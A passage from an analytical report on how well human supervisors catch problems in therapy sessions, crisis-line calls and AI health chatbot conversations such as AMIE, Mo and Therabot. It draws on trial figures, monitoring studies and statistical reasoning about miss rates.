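| Therapeutic alliance | 0.52 (−0.24 to 1.27) | 1.12 | 0.05 |
| Patients' symptoms | 0.24 (0.00 to 0.48) | 0.28 | 0.11 |

Only the effects of 0.95 and 1.12 were statistically significant. Trainees appear to benefit a good deal from having a supervisor. It seems to matter little whether she watches live, watches a video or listens to an account, though most of the comparisons in the last column were between methods that differed only in their technology. Each figure for competence and alliance in the last two columns rests on only three or four comparisons, and Schreyer and colleagues rated the certainty of the evidence as very low for all three outcomes.

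The estimates from one trial in the meta-analysis, a 2025 study of psychology students, favoured delayed over live supervision. The students had only one or two supervision sessions. When Schreyer and colleagues left out all trials that short, the overall effect on competence rose to 0.74 and became statistically significant.

Kühne and colleagues' systematic review covered 15 studies, four of which included some form of live intervention. Its most consistent finding was that therapists like supervision and consider it helpful. Supervision also seemed to improve therapists' skills and their alliance with patients, but the effects were small and had other possible explanations, so firm conclusions were impossible. Nearly half of the studies relied entirely on self-report questionnaires, which measure skill poorly because therapists overrate their own.

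### Why better therapists may not mean better patients

The estimated effect of supervision on patients is about half its effect on therapists, and the studies of live supervision alone found no effect on patients. Machuca and colleagues cite research in which people considered live supervision more helpful to the counsellor than to the client. In the interview *Daryl Chow on Reigniting Clinical Supervision*, the psychologist quotes an estimate by Rousmaniere and colleagues that supervision accounts for less than 1% of the variation in clients' outcomes. *Rethinking Psychotherapy Training and Supervision* (Vaz, McLeod and Nissen‐Lie, 2025) describes the research on skills and outcomes as mixed and often disappointing.

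Supervision can help patients by improving therapists' skills only if those skills affect patients' outcomes. Schreyer and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Webb and colleagues in which competence and adherence (how closely therapists followed the treatment manual) were almost unrelated to outcomes. A smaller meta-analysis found a modest link for competence and none for adherence.

As a rough calculation, suppose supervision raises therapists' competence by one standard deviation, and the correlation between competence and patients' improvement is 0.1. Patients would then gain about 0.1 standard deviations. Researchers would need about 1,600 patients in each group to detect so small a difference reliably. Weck and colleagues had 42 in total, too few to find an effect of this size.

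Supervision might still help patients in other ways. Kühne and colleagues describe a trial by Bambling and colleagues in which some therapists treating major depression had supervisors, who did not watch live, and others had none. Depression fell in all the groups, but the patients of supervised therapists were more satisfied and fewer of them dropped out.

Average symptom scores are also a poor measure of safety. If a supervisor helps a trainee respond properly to one suicidal patient in 200, that may save a life but barely change the average. A trial with 42 patients would probably not include such a case.

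### Clients who get worse without anyone noticing

A supervisor who watches a session sees what the therapist would have left out, but some clients are getting worse in ways that even someone present at every session does not recognise. In 2005, Hannan and colleagues asked 48 therapists, who were seeing 550 clients between them, which of their clients would end therapy worse off than they began. The researchers told them that about 8% of clients usually get worse, which would have been 44 people.

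The therapists predicted that three clients would get worse. Forty did, and only one of them was among those three. Even so, 509 of the therapists' 550 predictions were correct, one fewer than if they had predicted that nobody would get worse.

Clients in the study also filled in a routine 45-item questionnaire about their symptoms, relationships and daily life. A formula compared each client's scores with the usual progress of people who had started equally distressed. It flagged most of the 40 clients who got worse, but also some who did not.

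These therapists were judging their own work and probably wanted to believe in it, so a supervisor with no stake in the treatment might be less hopeful, but would also know each client less well. The therapists also had to predict how treatment would end, which is harder than noticing that someone is in trouble now. And clients can get worse for reasons outside therapy, such as losing a job or a parent. The study therefore does not measure how often supervisors miss deterioration or how much harm therapy causes. It does show that people can listen closely to someone for weeks without realising that the person is getting worse, which is a reason to doubt that a supervisor would notice slow harm just by reading along.

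Clinicians call the regular use of such questionnaires measurement-based care. *The Role of Measurement Based Care in Clinical Supervision* (Dastrup, 2022) reports that few training materials explain how supervisors should use them. Two trials in Kühne and colleagues' review suggest that passing the scores to supervisors does not help by itself. Grossl and colleagues compared two groups of therapists, with 138 patients in total, and passed the scores to supervisors in only one group. Therapists in that group were more satisfied with their supervision, but their patients did no better.

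In the other trial, by Davidson and colleagues, the therapist and the supervisor both received patients' scores, with alerts when a patient was getting worse. In the comparison group, only the therapist saw the scores, and there were no alerts. The comparison patients ended up less distressed, but the alerts probably weren't the reason, because those patients also had more sessions, the trial had only 41 patients, and many patients and therapists dropped out. Still, the alerts had no obvious benefit. A supervisor can learn from an alert that a patient is doing badly, but not why or what to change.

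A chatbot service could still use questionnaires to decide whose conversations a person should read from the beginning. It would have to allow for users who stop answering and users who feel better because they have come to depend on the chatbot.

### What carries over to chatbots

The supervisors in these trials mainly taught, and the researchers mostly measured skill, adherence and the alliance. A chatbot does not carry a supervisor's correction into its conversation with the next user, so most of the gains that Smith and colleagues found 20 weeks after the workshop have no equivalent for chatbots. The finding that delayed supervision teaches about as well as live supervision also does not show that it would protect a chatbot's users as well. Someone who reads a transcript the next day can help improve the system, but is too late to stop a user from acting on bad advice the night before.

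Maaß and colleagues' experiment with 69 students is the most relevant because it shows that an expert can improve a conversation as it happens. The improvement might be much smaller with a chatbot that is already good. Physicians who edited g-AMIE's diagnoses made them worse more often than better.

The supervisors also had an easier job than someone who watches a chatbot. Each followed a single conversation at the speed of human speech. A beginning therapist probably gives the supervisor something to correct every few minutes, which should protect the supervisor against the low-prevalence effect.

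The trials scored only the therapists, so it is unknown how many mistakes the supervisors missed. Researchers could measure this with much the same equipment by having an actor play a therapist who makes scripted mistakes at set times, such as ignoring a hint about suicide, while a supervisor watches and can interrupt by earpiece or text. They could then use the recording to work out what share of the mistakes the supervisor missed and how long she took to intervene on the others. They could also repeat the test with a chatbot's replies on the screen.

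## What silent listeners found on crisis lines

Researchers have sat in on thousands of crisis calls and recorded on a form what the worker did and didn't do. This resembles watching a chatbot more than most of the therapy trials do, because the listener follows a stranger's conversation from outside and some callers are in danger. But most of these listeners were there to rate calls, so their ratings are better evidence of what a supervisor could notice than of what she could prevent.

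### Supervision by telephone

A supervisor can listen to only one call at a time, so she learns about most of her team's calls only if a worker tells her. Shields, Adams and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of Safety Planning at 988 Crisis Centers in Missouri*, interviewed 28 staff at centres that answer 988, the US national crisis number. One counsellor said that supervisors review all of a new worker's calls and documents for the first 90 days, and after that the calls where the caller's life is most at risk. Supervisors also listen silently to live calls, go over cases with each worker every week, and expect workers to consult someone before contacting emergency services.

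Consulting works much like review on alert, except that the worker raises the alert. The supervisor will hear about a caller whom the worker recognises as suicidal, but probably not about one who only seems tired. Colleagues provide a further check. One Missouri counsellor described rolling her chair back and miming bubble-blowing to remind a colleague on the phone to suggest slow breathing. Under 988 Lifeline's *Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy* (2024), such a colleague does not count as a supervisor. A supervisor must regularly manage or train staff and know the current policy on callers at imminent risk.

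When a service grows, the number of staff per supervisor can rise quickly. At the Veterans Crisis Line, run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs, each supervisor had about ten responders before veterans could reach the line by dialling 988 and pressing 1, and about 20 afterwards, according to Government Executive's *VA should offer more support for Veterans Crisis Line personnel, watchdog says* (2024). Officials told the department's inspector general that more staff then needed retraining, which took up supervisors' time and may have made it harder to guide everyone else. The line has since hired more supervisors. GAO's *Veterans Crisis Line* (2025), an audit by Congress's watchdog, lists 132 supervisor posts for 1,280 responders. Even a supervisor who does nothing but listen can hear only about a tenth of what ten responders say when they are all on the phone.

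### Up to 20 conversations on a screen

Text lets a supervisor follow several conversations at once. At Crisis Text Line, an American charity whose volunteers answer texts from people in distress, supervisors in 2021 watched between three and 20 live conversations, according to Counseling Today. They could step in when a volunteer needed support, and they sorted incoming texts so that the people in greatest need went first. Supervisors could see a texter's phone number and volunteers could not, so only a supervisor could arrange help for a texter in danger who had not said where she was.

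Twenty conversations are probably too many for one supervisor to read in full, even though text messages are short. If an exchange of 40 words takes ten seconds to read and each conversation produces one every two minutes, she could follow at most 12 conversations, and fewer if she also had to sort the queue. With three open, she would be idle three-quarters of the time and might get bored. With 20, she would miss at least 40% of the text.

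Most conversations a supervisor reads will not be emergencies. In 2020, Crisis Text Line judged that 26,629 of its 1.4 million conversations, or about one in 50, involved an imminent risk of suicide, meaning that the texter had thoughts of suicide, a plan and the means, and wanted to act within 48 hours. If these conversations last no longer than the others, a supervisor with 20 conversations on her screen will have none of this kind about two-thirds of the time.

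The workers she watches may also be dividing their attention. Veterans Crisis Line responders take one phone call at a time but may have several texts or chats open. GAO found that their first reply to a text took less than 30 seconds on average when they had no other conversation open, and about a minute when they did. People were also more likely to abandon a conversation when the responder had others open. Nextgov's *National crisis and support hotline operations remained consistent despite staffing cuts* (2026) reports that average response times for texts and chats across the 988 network varied widely in fiscal 2025, while those for calls stayed steady.

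Text conversations should be easy to review afterwards, but only if the service keeps them. The Veterans Crisis Line began receiving texts in 2011 and took more than ten years to carry out a plan for saving them. *#VAFail*, an article by the campaign group Concerned Veterans for America, quotes the inspector general's finding that managers could not fully review how staff had handled texts, including those of a San Antonio veteran whose case the line had mishandled.

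### Workers who did not ask

*Comparing models of helper behavior to actual practice in telephone crisis intervention* (Mishara, Chagnon and Daigle, 2007) reports on 2,611 calls to 14 American crisis centres. Trained observers listened silently and rated each call as it happened. Mishara and colleagues concluded that the centres might have saved some lives, but that quality varied greatly between them and that workers did not assess suicide risk systematically and occasionally responded unacceptably.

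Joiner, Kalafat and colleagues (2007), in *Establishing Standards for the Assessment of Suicide Risk Among Callers*, give counts for 1,431 of the callers. Workers did not ask 723 of them, just over half, about suicide. On 46% of the calls where suicide did come up, workers did not ask about the means. Workers knew that 159 callers were considering suicide and had chosen a method, but asked only 30 of them whether an attempt was already under way.

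The observers judged that workers and callers had good initial rapport in 81% of calls, and that nearly half of the callers were less helpless by the end. A supervisor relying on her general impression could easily have approved a warm, useful conversation in which nobody asked about suicide.

In 33 of the monitored calls, a suicide attempt was in progress. Gould, Lake and colleagues (2016), in *Helping Callers to the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline*, report that emergency services are known to have gone out in 6 of these cases and that the caller changed their mind in 8. In the other 19, the observers noticed nothing that reduced the risk. Some of those 19 callers may still have avoided harm, because a centre could have sent help without the observer knowing, or the caller could have stopped after hanging up. Better listening would not have helped, because the observers had recognised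 all 33 attempts. The first three of the four steps of a catch had succeeded, but there was no one who would act.

Gould and colleagues describe another study, in which centres began an emergency rescue in 37.9% of cases where callers had done something to kill themselves just before calling. The Lifeline responded to these findings by writing a policy on when workers should intervene.

### RAND's two listeners

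In 2014 two raters from RAND, an American research institute, visited ten Californian crisis centres and listened live to 241 calls. Jaycox, Ramchand and colleagues describe the form the raters used in *RAND's Silent Monitoring Protocol for Assessing Suicide Crisis Line Call Content*. For each question about suicide, the rater noted whether the worker had asked it, whether the caller had offered the answer unprompted, and whether the worker had followed up. The raters also scored the worker's manner and the caller's distress at the beginning and end of the call. The form included a box for inappropriate behaviour, such as falling asleep or laughing at the caller.

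The raters could act only if a caller was at imminent risk and this was still unresolved when the call ended. They could then speak to a supervisor at the centre, and they recorded whether the centre was already sending help, whether their message had prompted it to, or why it would not. Some centres, for instance, might refuse without the caller's consent. This arrangement came from Gould's earlier monitoring studies. It lets raters respond to an emergency they overhear, but it is slow. The average call lasted 14 minutes, so a rater who recognised the danger in the fourth minute might wait another ten before telling anyone.

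*Suicide Prevention Hotlines in California* (Acosta, Whitley and colleagues, 2017) reports that workers asked 69% of callers whether they were currently thinking of suicide, 25% whether they had thought of it recently, and 21% whether they had ever attempted it. The national guidelines recommended asking every caller all three questions. The share asked about current thoughts was higher than in Mishara and colleagues' study, where it was about half, possibly because those guidelines came into force in 2007. But the centres were also different, and the Californian workers knew that someone might be listening, which may have reminded them to ask.

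The share of callers at risk of suicide ranged from 3% at one centre to 57% at another. No centre contributed more than 33 calls, so the 3% must be a single caller. If the true share were about a fifth everywhere, samples of 24 calls would mostly fall between 4% and 38%, so chance could explain the lowest figure but probably not the highest. A supervisor at the centre with the highest share would hear a suicidal caller in about every second call, while one at the centre with the lowest might go a whole shift without hearing any. The low-prevalence effect would make the second supervisor more likely to miss a suicidal caller when one did call.

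Centres also differed considerably in how often their workers asked about suicide, but not in how satisfied the raters thought callers were. Every centre's average satisfaction rating fell between 3.2 and 3.9 on a five-point scale. A manager who looked only at these ratings could not have told which centres were skipping the questions about suicide.

### What a checklist catches

Before the main study, both raters scored the same 18 calls separately. They agreed much better about facts than about quality.

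| What the raters judged | How often they gave the same answer |
|---|---|
| Past suicide attempt | 94% |
| Past suicidal thoughts | 89% |
| Current suicidal thoughts | 80% |
| Whether the worker solved problems jointly with the caller | 72% |
| Rapport between worker and caller | 50% |

With 18 calls, 94% and 80% differ by only two or three calls, but the gap between the top and bottom of the table is probably real. On finer scales, the raters' agreement (where 1 is perfect) was only 0.37 on whether the worker was respectful and 0.00 on whether the worker let callers talk about their feelings. As with Jafari and colleagues' psychiatrists, the zero may partly reflect a lack of variation, if nearly every worker did let callers talk.

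Omissions are usually hard to notice, as when physicians in Biro and colleagues' simulation overlooked a possible blood clot. A checklist makes them easier to notice because the listener only has to track specific items, such as whether the worker has asked about suicide yet, rather than work out what a good conversation would have contained.

A live supervisor also needs to know how long to wait for a worker to ask about suicide, since the worker may be about to ask at any point until the call ends. The 988 Lifeline now requires workers to ask everyone whether they have had thoughts of suicide in the past few days and whether they have done anything to harm themselves today, and recommends asking within roughly five minutes, or five to seven messages. A supervisor who hasn't seen these questions by the eighth message has a reason to prompt the worker. The timing has to suit the service,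 though. Crisis Text Line's volunteers are taught to build some trust before asking these questions, so a supervisor who applied the 988 timing there would interrupt volunteers who were following their training.

A counsellor can also easily complete a checklist while handling the call badly. One counsellor interviewed by Shields and colleagues complained about co-workers who read the template's questions word for word without adapting them to the caller, which would still produce a form that looked complete.

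### What callers leave unsaid

Kalafat, Gould and colleagues (2007), in *An evaluation of crisis hotline outcomes. Part 1*, followed up 801 callers whom eight centres had classed as in crisis but not suicidal. According to Joiner and colleagues, 52 of them (6.5%) said afterwards that they were having suicidal thoughts when they called. Twenty-seven of the 52 said they had told the worker. The centres had not done a risk assessment with any of them.

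If those 27 remembered correctly, a silent listener could have heard what the worker missed or failed to record. The other 25 apparently did not mention being suicidal, so a listener could only have noticed that the worker had not asked.

Asking does not guarantee an honest answer either. A Missouri counsellor told Shields and colleagues that when she brings up access to lethal means, callers may suddenly insist they are fine. Some fear she will send the police or have them taken to hospital. *Patterns of Signs That Telephone Crisis Support Workers Associate with Suicide Risk* (Hunt, Wilson and colleagues, 2018) cites a review which found that about half of people who died by suicide had not directly said they were suicidal.

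Workers therefore have to infer risk from other signs, which they interpret differently for different callers. Hunt and colleagues asked 137 Australian crisis workers how much risk they associated with 11 signs, such as feeling trapped or sleeping badly. The ratings fell into three groups, which the researchers called mood, hopelessness and anger. Recklessness was in the anger group for male callers, while withdrawal from other people and heavier drinking or drug use were in the mood group for female callers. A supervisor who groups the signs differently from the worker might hear the same call and reach a different conclusion.

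*Large-scale Analysis of Counseling Conversations* notes that supervisors in text counselling have only the words to go on. A telephone listener might also hear crying, slurred speech or nearby traffic. RAND's raters, who could hear callers' voices, agreed very closely (0.92) about how distressed callers were at the start of a call.

Silence is also harder to interpret in text. A caller who has stopped talking may still be audibly breathing, but a texter who has stopped replying may be making dinner or may have taken an overdose. According to *Adapting from Downturns* (2026), crisis counsellors have stock phrases for this moment, such as asking texters whether they have "stepped away from" their phone. Sometimes the counsellor causes the delay because she is answering someone else. A chatbot's supervisor has the advantage that the chatbot replies within seconds, so a long gap nearly always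 means the user has stopped writing.

### Software that scores every call

Human reviewers hear only a small share of calls, even when they work from recordings. Protocall Services' *A 988 operator, faced with a flood of calls, turns to AI* (2023) reports that the Oregon company, which answers 988 calls for New Mexico and as a national backup, took about 560,000 calls in a year and reviewed less than 3% of them, most chosen at random. If a worker forgets to ask about suicide in one call in 50, reviewers who sample 3% of her calls will find about one such lapse for every 1,700 calls she takes.

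Protocall and the software company Lyssn therefore developed a program to check recordings for risk assessment. Imel, Pace and colleagues (2024) labelled every statement in 476 crisis calls and used the calls to train and test it. The program agreed with human raters on whether a call contained any risk assessment almost as well as the raters agreed with each other. Its F1 score for detecting particular kinds of question averaged 0.86 for whole calls and 0.66 for single statements. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of real instances that a program finds with the share of its flags that are right. Four of the researchers own shares in Lyssn.

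The lower score matters more for live supervision because a program that prompts a supervisor mid-call has to judge each statement as it comes, while a reviewer checking whether the worker ever asked about suicide can wait for the whole call. Statements about suicide risk are also rare. Imel and colleagues found 2,315 among the 97,028 caller statements in the data, or about five per call, so a supervisor who listened in for one minute would probably hear none.

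It is less certain that such scores improve anyone's work. Trial listings on Syfrah and PlainTrial describe an experiment at Protocall in which the software scores every recorded call for empathy, active listening and seven risk questions. The experiment began in April 2024 with a target of 50 participants, and its organisers expected to finish in August 2026.

Other programs judge how much danger the caller is in, which is harder than judging the worker's questions. *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* (2026) reports that language models had more trouble identifying milder suicidal thoughts than high risk. *Automating multi-label crisis detection in psychological support hotlines with pre-trained models* reports an F1 score of about 0.80 for finding high-risk calls to a hotline in Hangzhou, China, but half of the 1,057 calls in that study were high-risk. Suppose the program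 found 80% of the high-risk calls and 80% of its flags were right. It would have wrongly flagged about 20% of the other calls. On a line where 5% of calls were high-risk, only about 17% of the same program's flags would be right.

A program can also score how well a conversation went but miss what went wrong. In *Adapting from Downturns*, a language model read the last six turns of text conversations and rated how well each had ended, from 1 to 5. It gave 3 or less to 94% of the conversations in which the texter had stopped replying, but overall its scores correlated only moderately (0.47) with whether the texter had stopped replying. The last six turns would look excellent if the texter said a grateful goodbye, even if the counsellor had never asked about suicide.

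### Callers outside the sample

The monitoring studies leave out some of the people a supervisor would worry about most. RAND's raters did not listen to callers who were under 18, spoke no English, or were too psychotic or intoxicated to consent. They spent two to four days at each centre, so their figures for a single centre could reflect an unusual week. In a later study of 491 calls involving imminent risk, the workers filled in the forms themselves, so the study could not include danger they had failed to recognise.

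Researchers also lose touch with most suicidal callers. In *An evaluation of crisis hotline outcomes. Part 2* (2007), 380 of 1,085 took part in a follow-up within three weeks. When interviewers asked an open question about what had helped, 44 of these callers (11.6%) said the call had kept them from killing or harming themselves. *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline Now 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline* (Gould, 2025) describes interviews in which 88.1% of suicidal callers thought the call had stopped them from killing themselves. Much of the difference may be due to how the interviewers asked. In both studies, callers who had died could not be interviewed, and those who had hung up in anger were probably less likely to agree to an interview.

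Crisis line workers seldom find out what happened to their callers. One Missouri counsellor had learned how some fatal and near-fatal calls ended, but said that most of the time "we really just don't know". A supervisor who decided not to step in because the caller sounded calm would usually have no way to learn that she was wrong.

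## AI health conversations watched by clinicians

Listeners on crisis lines often heard human workers leave out something important, but clinicians who have supervised AI health services have seldom found a reason to step in. Detailed accounts of this supervision exist for three services: AMIE in Boston, Alan's Mo in France, and Therabot, the therapy chatbot that Nicholas Jacobson's team built at Dartmouth. The physician supervising AMIE read each message as it appeared, the doctor supervising Mo had 15 minutes, and Therabot's staff usually took up to an hour. The low number of interventions could mean the AI made few dangerous mistakes, or the supervisors overlooked some.

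### A physician for every chat

Between April and November 2025, 100 patients of a primary care practice at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center completed a chat with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment. AMIE asked about their symptoms, summarised what it had understood so they could correct it, and then listed possible diagnoses for them to discuss with their doctor. Seven internists shared the supervision, one per chat, and watched each chat from beginning to end.

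Brodeur and colleagues trained these supervisors to interrupt on any of four stop criteria, conditions written down in advance on which a supervisor must step in:

1. The supervisor is immediately concerned that the patient will harm themselves or someone else.
2. The patient shows significant emotional distress because of the interaction with the AI.
3. The supervisor sees a potential for clinical harm in the conversation.
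4. The patient asks to end the session.

Supervisors don't need to interpret a patient's request to stop, but they must rely almost entirely on their own judgement to recognise "potential for clinical harm". Brodeur and colleagues deliberately left room for judgement so that the criteria would cover situations they had not foreseen. However, two good physicians could watch the same chat and disagree about whether to end it.

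No supervisor ended a chat. On three occasions a supervisor addressed the patient, during the chat or at the end. One supervisor asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, and there was none. Another explained when the patient should seek emergency care. A third corrected AMIE, which had told a patient that the date of a past operation was in the future.

Anyone could have caught the wrong date by checking a calendar. The question about symptoms was harder to think of, because the supervisor apparently had to notice that the conversation had not yet ruled out an emergency. Most of the physicians in Biro and colleagues' simulation missed omissions of this kind. Unlike a silent reader, the Boston supervisor could also address the omission by asking the patient.

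Each chat ended with a debrief on the same video call, in which the supervisor answered the patient's questions and corrected any errors she had noticed. The debrief may also have made supervisors less inclined to interrupt, because a physician who sees a doubtful diagnosis on the screen has little reason to end the chat if she can correct it ten minutes later. Without a debrief, supervisors might have stopped some chats, even with the same chatbot and stop criteria.

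As a further check, the clinic sent the transcript and a summary to the doctor seeing the patient. In 16 of the 60 surveys these doctors returned, they said they had not had a chance to read the material.

Five of the seven supervisors gave interviews afterwards. They said the hardest part of the job was getting patients started, since some needed help with passwords, microphone permissions and screen sharing. During the chats, they mostly observed. They thought AMIE was thorough and compared it to a resident, a doctor in specialist training. They worried about situations they had not encountered, such as a patient who needed urgent care, or an anxious one whose fears AMIE might encourage.

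They also mentioned that chats with older patients could take a long time, because these patients typed slowly and took many medicines. Slow chats with complicated patients give supervisors more time to lose focus and more details to miss. But seven supervisors shared about a hundred chats over eight months, or about 14 each, so repetition was unlikely to tire them. Each supervisor also had little chance of seeing a rare problem. If one chat in a hundred had contained something serious, that chance would have been about 13%.

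### What no stops in 100 chats can show

A run of 100 chats without a stop does not mean that the true rate is zero. If supervisors would stop a share $p$ of all chats in the long run, the chance of seeing no stops in $n$ chats is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate still reasonably compatible with the result is usually taken to be the one at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

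The 3 in what statisticians call the rule of three comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. With 100 chats, the true rate of stops could be as high as about 3%.

The study therefore gives good evidence that supervisors would not have to stop one chat in ten, but its results can't be used to distinguish a rate of one in a hundred from one in a thousand. If the true rate were one in a thousand, about 90% of studies this size would have no stops. Bringing the upper limit down to one in a thousand would take 3,000 chats without a stop, or about 20 years at the pace of the Boston study.

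The rule also assumes that all the chats carry the same risk. After 50 chats, the researchers replaced AMIE's underlying model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash because AMIE had become slow. They expected little loss of quality and may well have been right. But each model handled only about 50 chats, so the limit for either one alone is 6%.

The 3% is an upper limit on how often supervisors judge a stop necessary, and the share of chats that need stopping could be higher. If supervisors recognise only half of the chats they ought to stop, that share could be as high as 6%. If they miss two-thirds, as Biro and colleagues' physicians did with faulty drafts, it could be as high as 9%. These figures are upper limits, not estimates, and there may have been no such chats to miss.

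The patients were also less likely than most to need a supervisor to stop the conversation. Clinic staff had already directed anyone who needed emergency care elsewhere. The researchers excluded pregnant patients and anyone whose main complaint concerned mental health, so supervisors had little reason to apply the self-harm criterion. None of the patients went on to need emergency care, so the study did not test whether AMIE would send a real patient to hospital in time, or whether a supervisor would notice if it didn't.

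This screening failed to exclude two of the 114 patients who began. During the chat, one turned out to have a reason for exclusion related to pregnancy, and the other had one related to mental health. Neither patient's complaint on file was what they really wanted to talk about. A service that tries to keep out mental health problems by asking people why they are booking will still get some, and its supervisors need to know how to respond.

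Patients also knew that a physician was reading what they typed. Brodeur and colleagues suspect that this kept some of them from challenging the chatbot with claims they had found online. Such challenges can lead a language model to give worse answers, and people typing alone at home might make them more often.

### Fifteen minutes at Alan

Alan's doctors did not have to read Mo's conversations as they happened, and they could look after other patients at the same time. Lizée and colleagues' figures cover three weeks in September and October 2024. Models have become much more capable since then, so Mo's error rate is a poor guide to what a supervisor would see today, but how Alan organised the checking is still instructive.

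Mo itself screened the 1,566 conversations and left 640 (41%) to humans, because they concerned insurance or paperwork or because the patient showed signs of mental distress. Alan offered Mo to a random half of the remaining patients; 340 accepted and 298 completed the conversation. The doctors rated 45 of Mo's 1,265 messages as poor and hid 3, none of which had caused harm.

A doctor could meet every deadline for rating Mo's messages and still be too late to protect the patient during the conversation. At the usual pace of about 80 seconds an exchange, the last of four messages from Mo would appear about four minutes after the first, when the doctor would still have 11 minutes to rate the first one. Lizée and colleagues report the deadline but not how long doctors usually took, so some may have read along while others opened the conversation after it ended.

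Alan's main safeguard came at the end, when a doctor had to read the whole conversation and write to the patient to confirm or correct Mo's advice. Like the debrief in Boston, this kept patients from relying on the AI alone. It was slower than the debrief, though, because a patient who had already put the phone away might not see the correction until later.

The doctors found fault with more messages than the three they hid. They gave 48 messages one of the two lowest ratings and left 45 of them on the patient's screen. Many of these may have only been unclear, and having to take over after hiding a message would have discouraged doctors from hiding one that was slightly off. The doctors also reported potentially dangerous inaccuracies in one conversation, yet they rated no conversation as dangerous overall. By the rule of three, finding no dangerous conversations among 298 is compatible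 with a true rate of up to about 1%.

This limit has the same weakness as the one for AMIE. The doctor who supervised a conversation also rated it. A doctor who did not know that two drugs interact would let the message pass and then give the conversation a good rating.

### An hour behind Therabot

The Therabot trial produced far more text than the other two studies. Olisaeloka and colleagues call its oversight the most rigorous in their review because clinicians supervised every response. Staff read the replies after Therabot had sent them, rather than approving them in advance. National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, a summary of the trial paper, describes the supervision as "post-transmission" and adds that staff contacted participants to correct inappropriate replies.

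Jacobson describes this work in *Can a Chatbot Treat Depression?* (2025), an episode of the podcast *What's Your Problem?*. During the first half of the trial, he read every message between participants and the chatbot, nearly always within about an hour, and other team members were reading too. He slept little, and participants often wrote in the middle of the night because they couldn't sleep either. Someone who got bad advice at two in the morning could have acted on it before anyone on the team saw it.

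The team had a faster procedure for emergencies. Hepburn reports in *The Generative AI Therapy Chatbot Will See You Now* that a separate model checked the conversation for signs of crisis. When it found any, a button began to flash that could connect the participant to 911, the 988 line or Crisis Text Line, and a member of the care team called or texted. Therabot kept talking even if the participant ignored the button and the calls, because Jacobson thought it could be dangerous to cut off someone who was refusing other help. The crisis-detection model sometimes reacted to people who were talking about death but had no intention of harming themselves.

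Staff contacted participants 15 times about safety. That total does not distinguish problems the software found from those a reader noticed first, so it is hard to say what having people read the conversations added in emergencies.

Its value is clearer in the 13 corrections. Jacobson says participants described medical symptoms to Therabot, which the team had not expected. Some wrote in detail about what seemed to be a sexually transmitted infection and asked how to treat it. Therabot should have told them to see a doctor, but it gave medical advice, most of which Jacobson considered fairly reasonable. The team then wrote to these participants and recommended seeing a doctor. Software that looks for signs of crisis isn't designed to flag a calm question about a rash. Reading everything is expensive, but it can reveal kinds of problems that the designers of the alerts did not anticipate.

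The 106 people offered Therabot sent an average of 260 messages each, with a range of 1 to 1,557. They sent about 27,500 messages in total and presumably received about as many replies. Staff corrected roughly one reply in 2,100, and they intervened about once in every thousand exchanges if the safety contacts are included. This matches the base rate assumed earlier for the supervisor with 100,000 messages, so the low-prevalence effect probably applied to the staff reading Therabot's conversations too.

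Olisaeloka and colleagues report that the trial also excluded people with suicidal thoughts, severe depression, mania or psychosis, who are among those most likely to need help. Staff still had 15 reasons to contact someone about safety, so staff at a service open to everyone should expect more.

### What each service counted

| | AMIE | Mo | Therabot |
|---|---|---|---|
| When a person read each message | As it appeared | Within 15 minutes | Usually within about an hour |
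| Who read it | One of seven internists | A general practitioner working on the chat service | Clinicians and researchers |
| How much they read | 100 completed chats | 1,265 AI messages, 298 completed chats | About 27,500 messages from 106 people, plus the replies |
| What they did | No stops, 3 remarks | 3 messages hidden, 45 rated poor | 15 safety contacts, 13 corrections |
| When users heard from a clinician | After every chat | After every chat | When staff saw a problem |
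| Who or what was left out | Emergencies, pregnancy, mental health complaints | Mental distress, insurance and paperwork | Suicidal thoughts, severe depression, mania, psychosis |

These numbers can't show which service was safest, because the ranking depends on what is counted. Doctors hid about one in 420 of Mo's messages, five times the rate at which Therabot's staff corrected messages (about one in 2,100). Mo looks far better if we instead compare people with conversations, since Therabot's staff made 28 contacts with 106 participants, about one for every four people, while Alan's doctors hid messages in at most one conversation in a hundred. But people and conversations aren't equivalent units. A Therabot participant might have talked about a divorce every night for a month, while a patient at Alan might have asked one question about a cough. The two teams also had different reasons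 for stepping in, since Therabot's staff corrected advice that Alan's doctors would have welcomed from Mo.

Publications disagree about whether the Therabot trial had any adverse events. Olisaeloka and colleagues count the 13 corrections as adverse events, but *Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care*, a report on another therapy chatbot, says the trial had none. Olisaeloka and colleagues point out that none of the 21 studies they reviewed defined what an adverse event is for a chatbot.

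None of the three services has reported a miss rate. The Boston study came closest to measuring one. The researchers paused after the first ten patients so that staff could read all the transcripts and check that the supervision was working. The review led to no changes. Later, three physicians who had not supervised the chat in question rated each of 98 conversations. They gave unfavourable ratings only for incomplete histories, such as four cases where AMIE had not asked enough about the patient's family.

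Those physicians judged the quality of AMIE's conversation, not the supervisor's decisions. Brodeur and colleagues could also have asked them to mark every point in the same transcripts where a supervisor should have spoken, then compared those marks with what the supervisor did. That would have given a miss rate, although one based on very few cases.

Other results in the study suggest what such a comparison might have found. One doctor who had read the transcript said in the survey that using AMIE to prepare for the visit had been somewhat harmful. The supervisor may have let a problem pass, or the patient may have arrived convinced of the wrong diagnosis. In 10 of the 98 cases, the list AMIE gave the patient did not include the diagnosis that doctors had settled on eight weeks later. A supervisor could hardly have known this at the time, because doctors often needed an examination or a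 test to reach the diagnosis. A missing diagnosis also matters little if the patient is about to see a doctor.

Therabot's team could have compared two readers' separate lists of problems, since several people read the same messages. At Alan, a second doctor could have read a random sample of conversations without seeing the first doctor's ratings.

Satisfaction scores can't fill the gap. Patients who were offered Mo rated their conversations 4.58 out of 5, compared with 4.42 for those who were not, and Boston patients thought better of AI after talking to AMIE. But the Boston patients answered the survey after the debrief, and at Alan the survey link came with the doctor's closing messages, so in both places patients were rating an AI together with a doctor who had just checked its work.

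### Other services with a person watching

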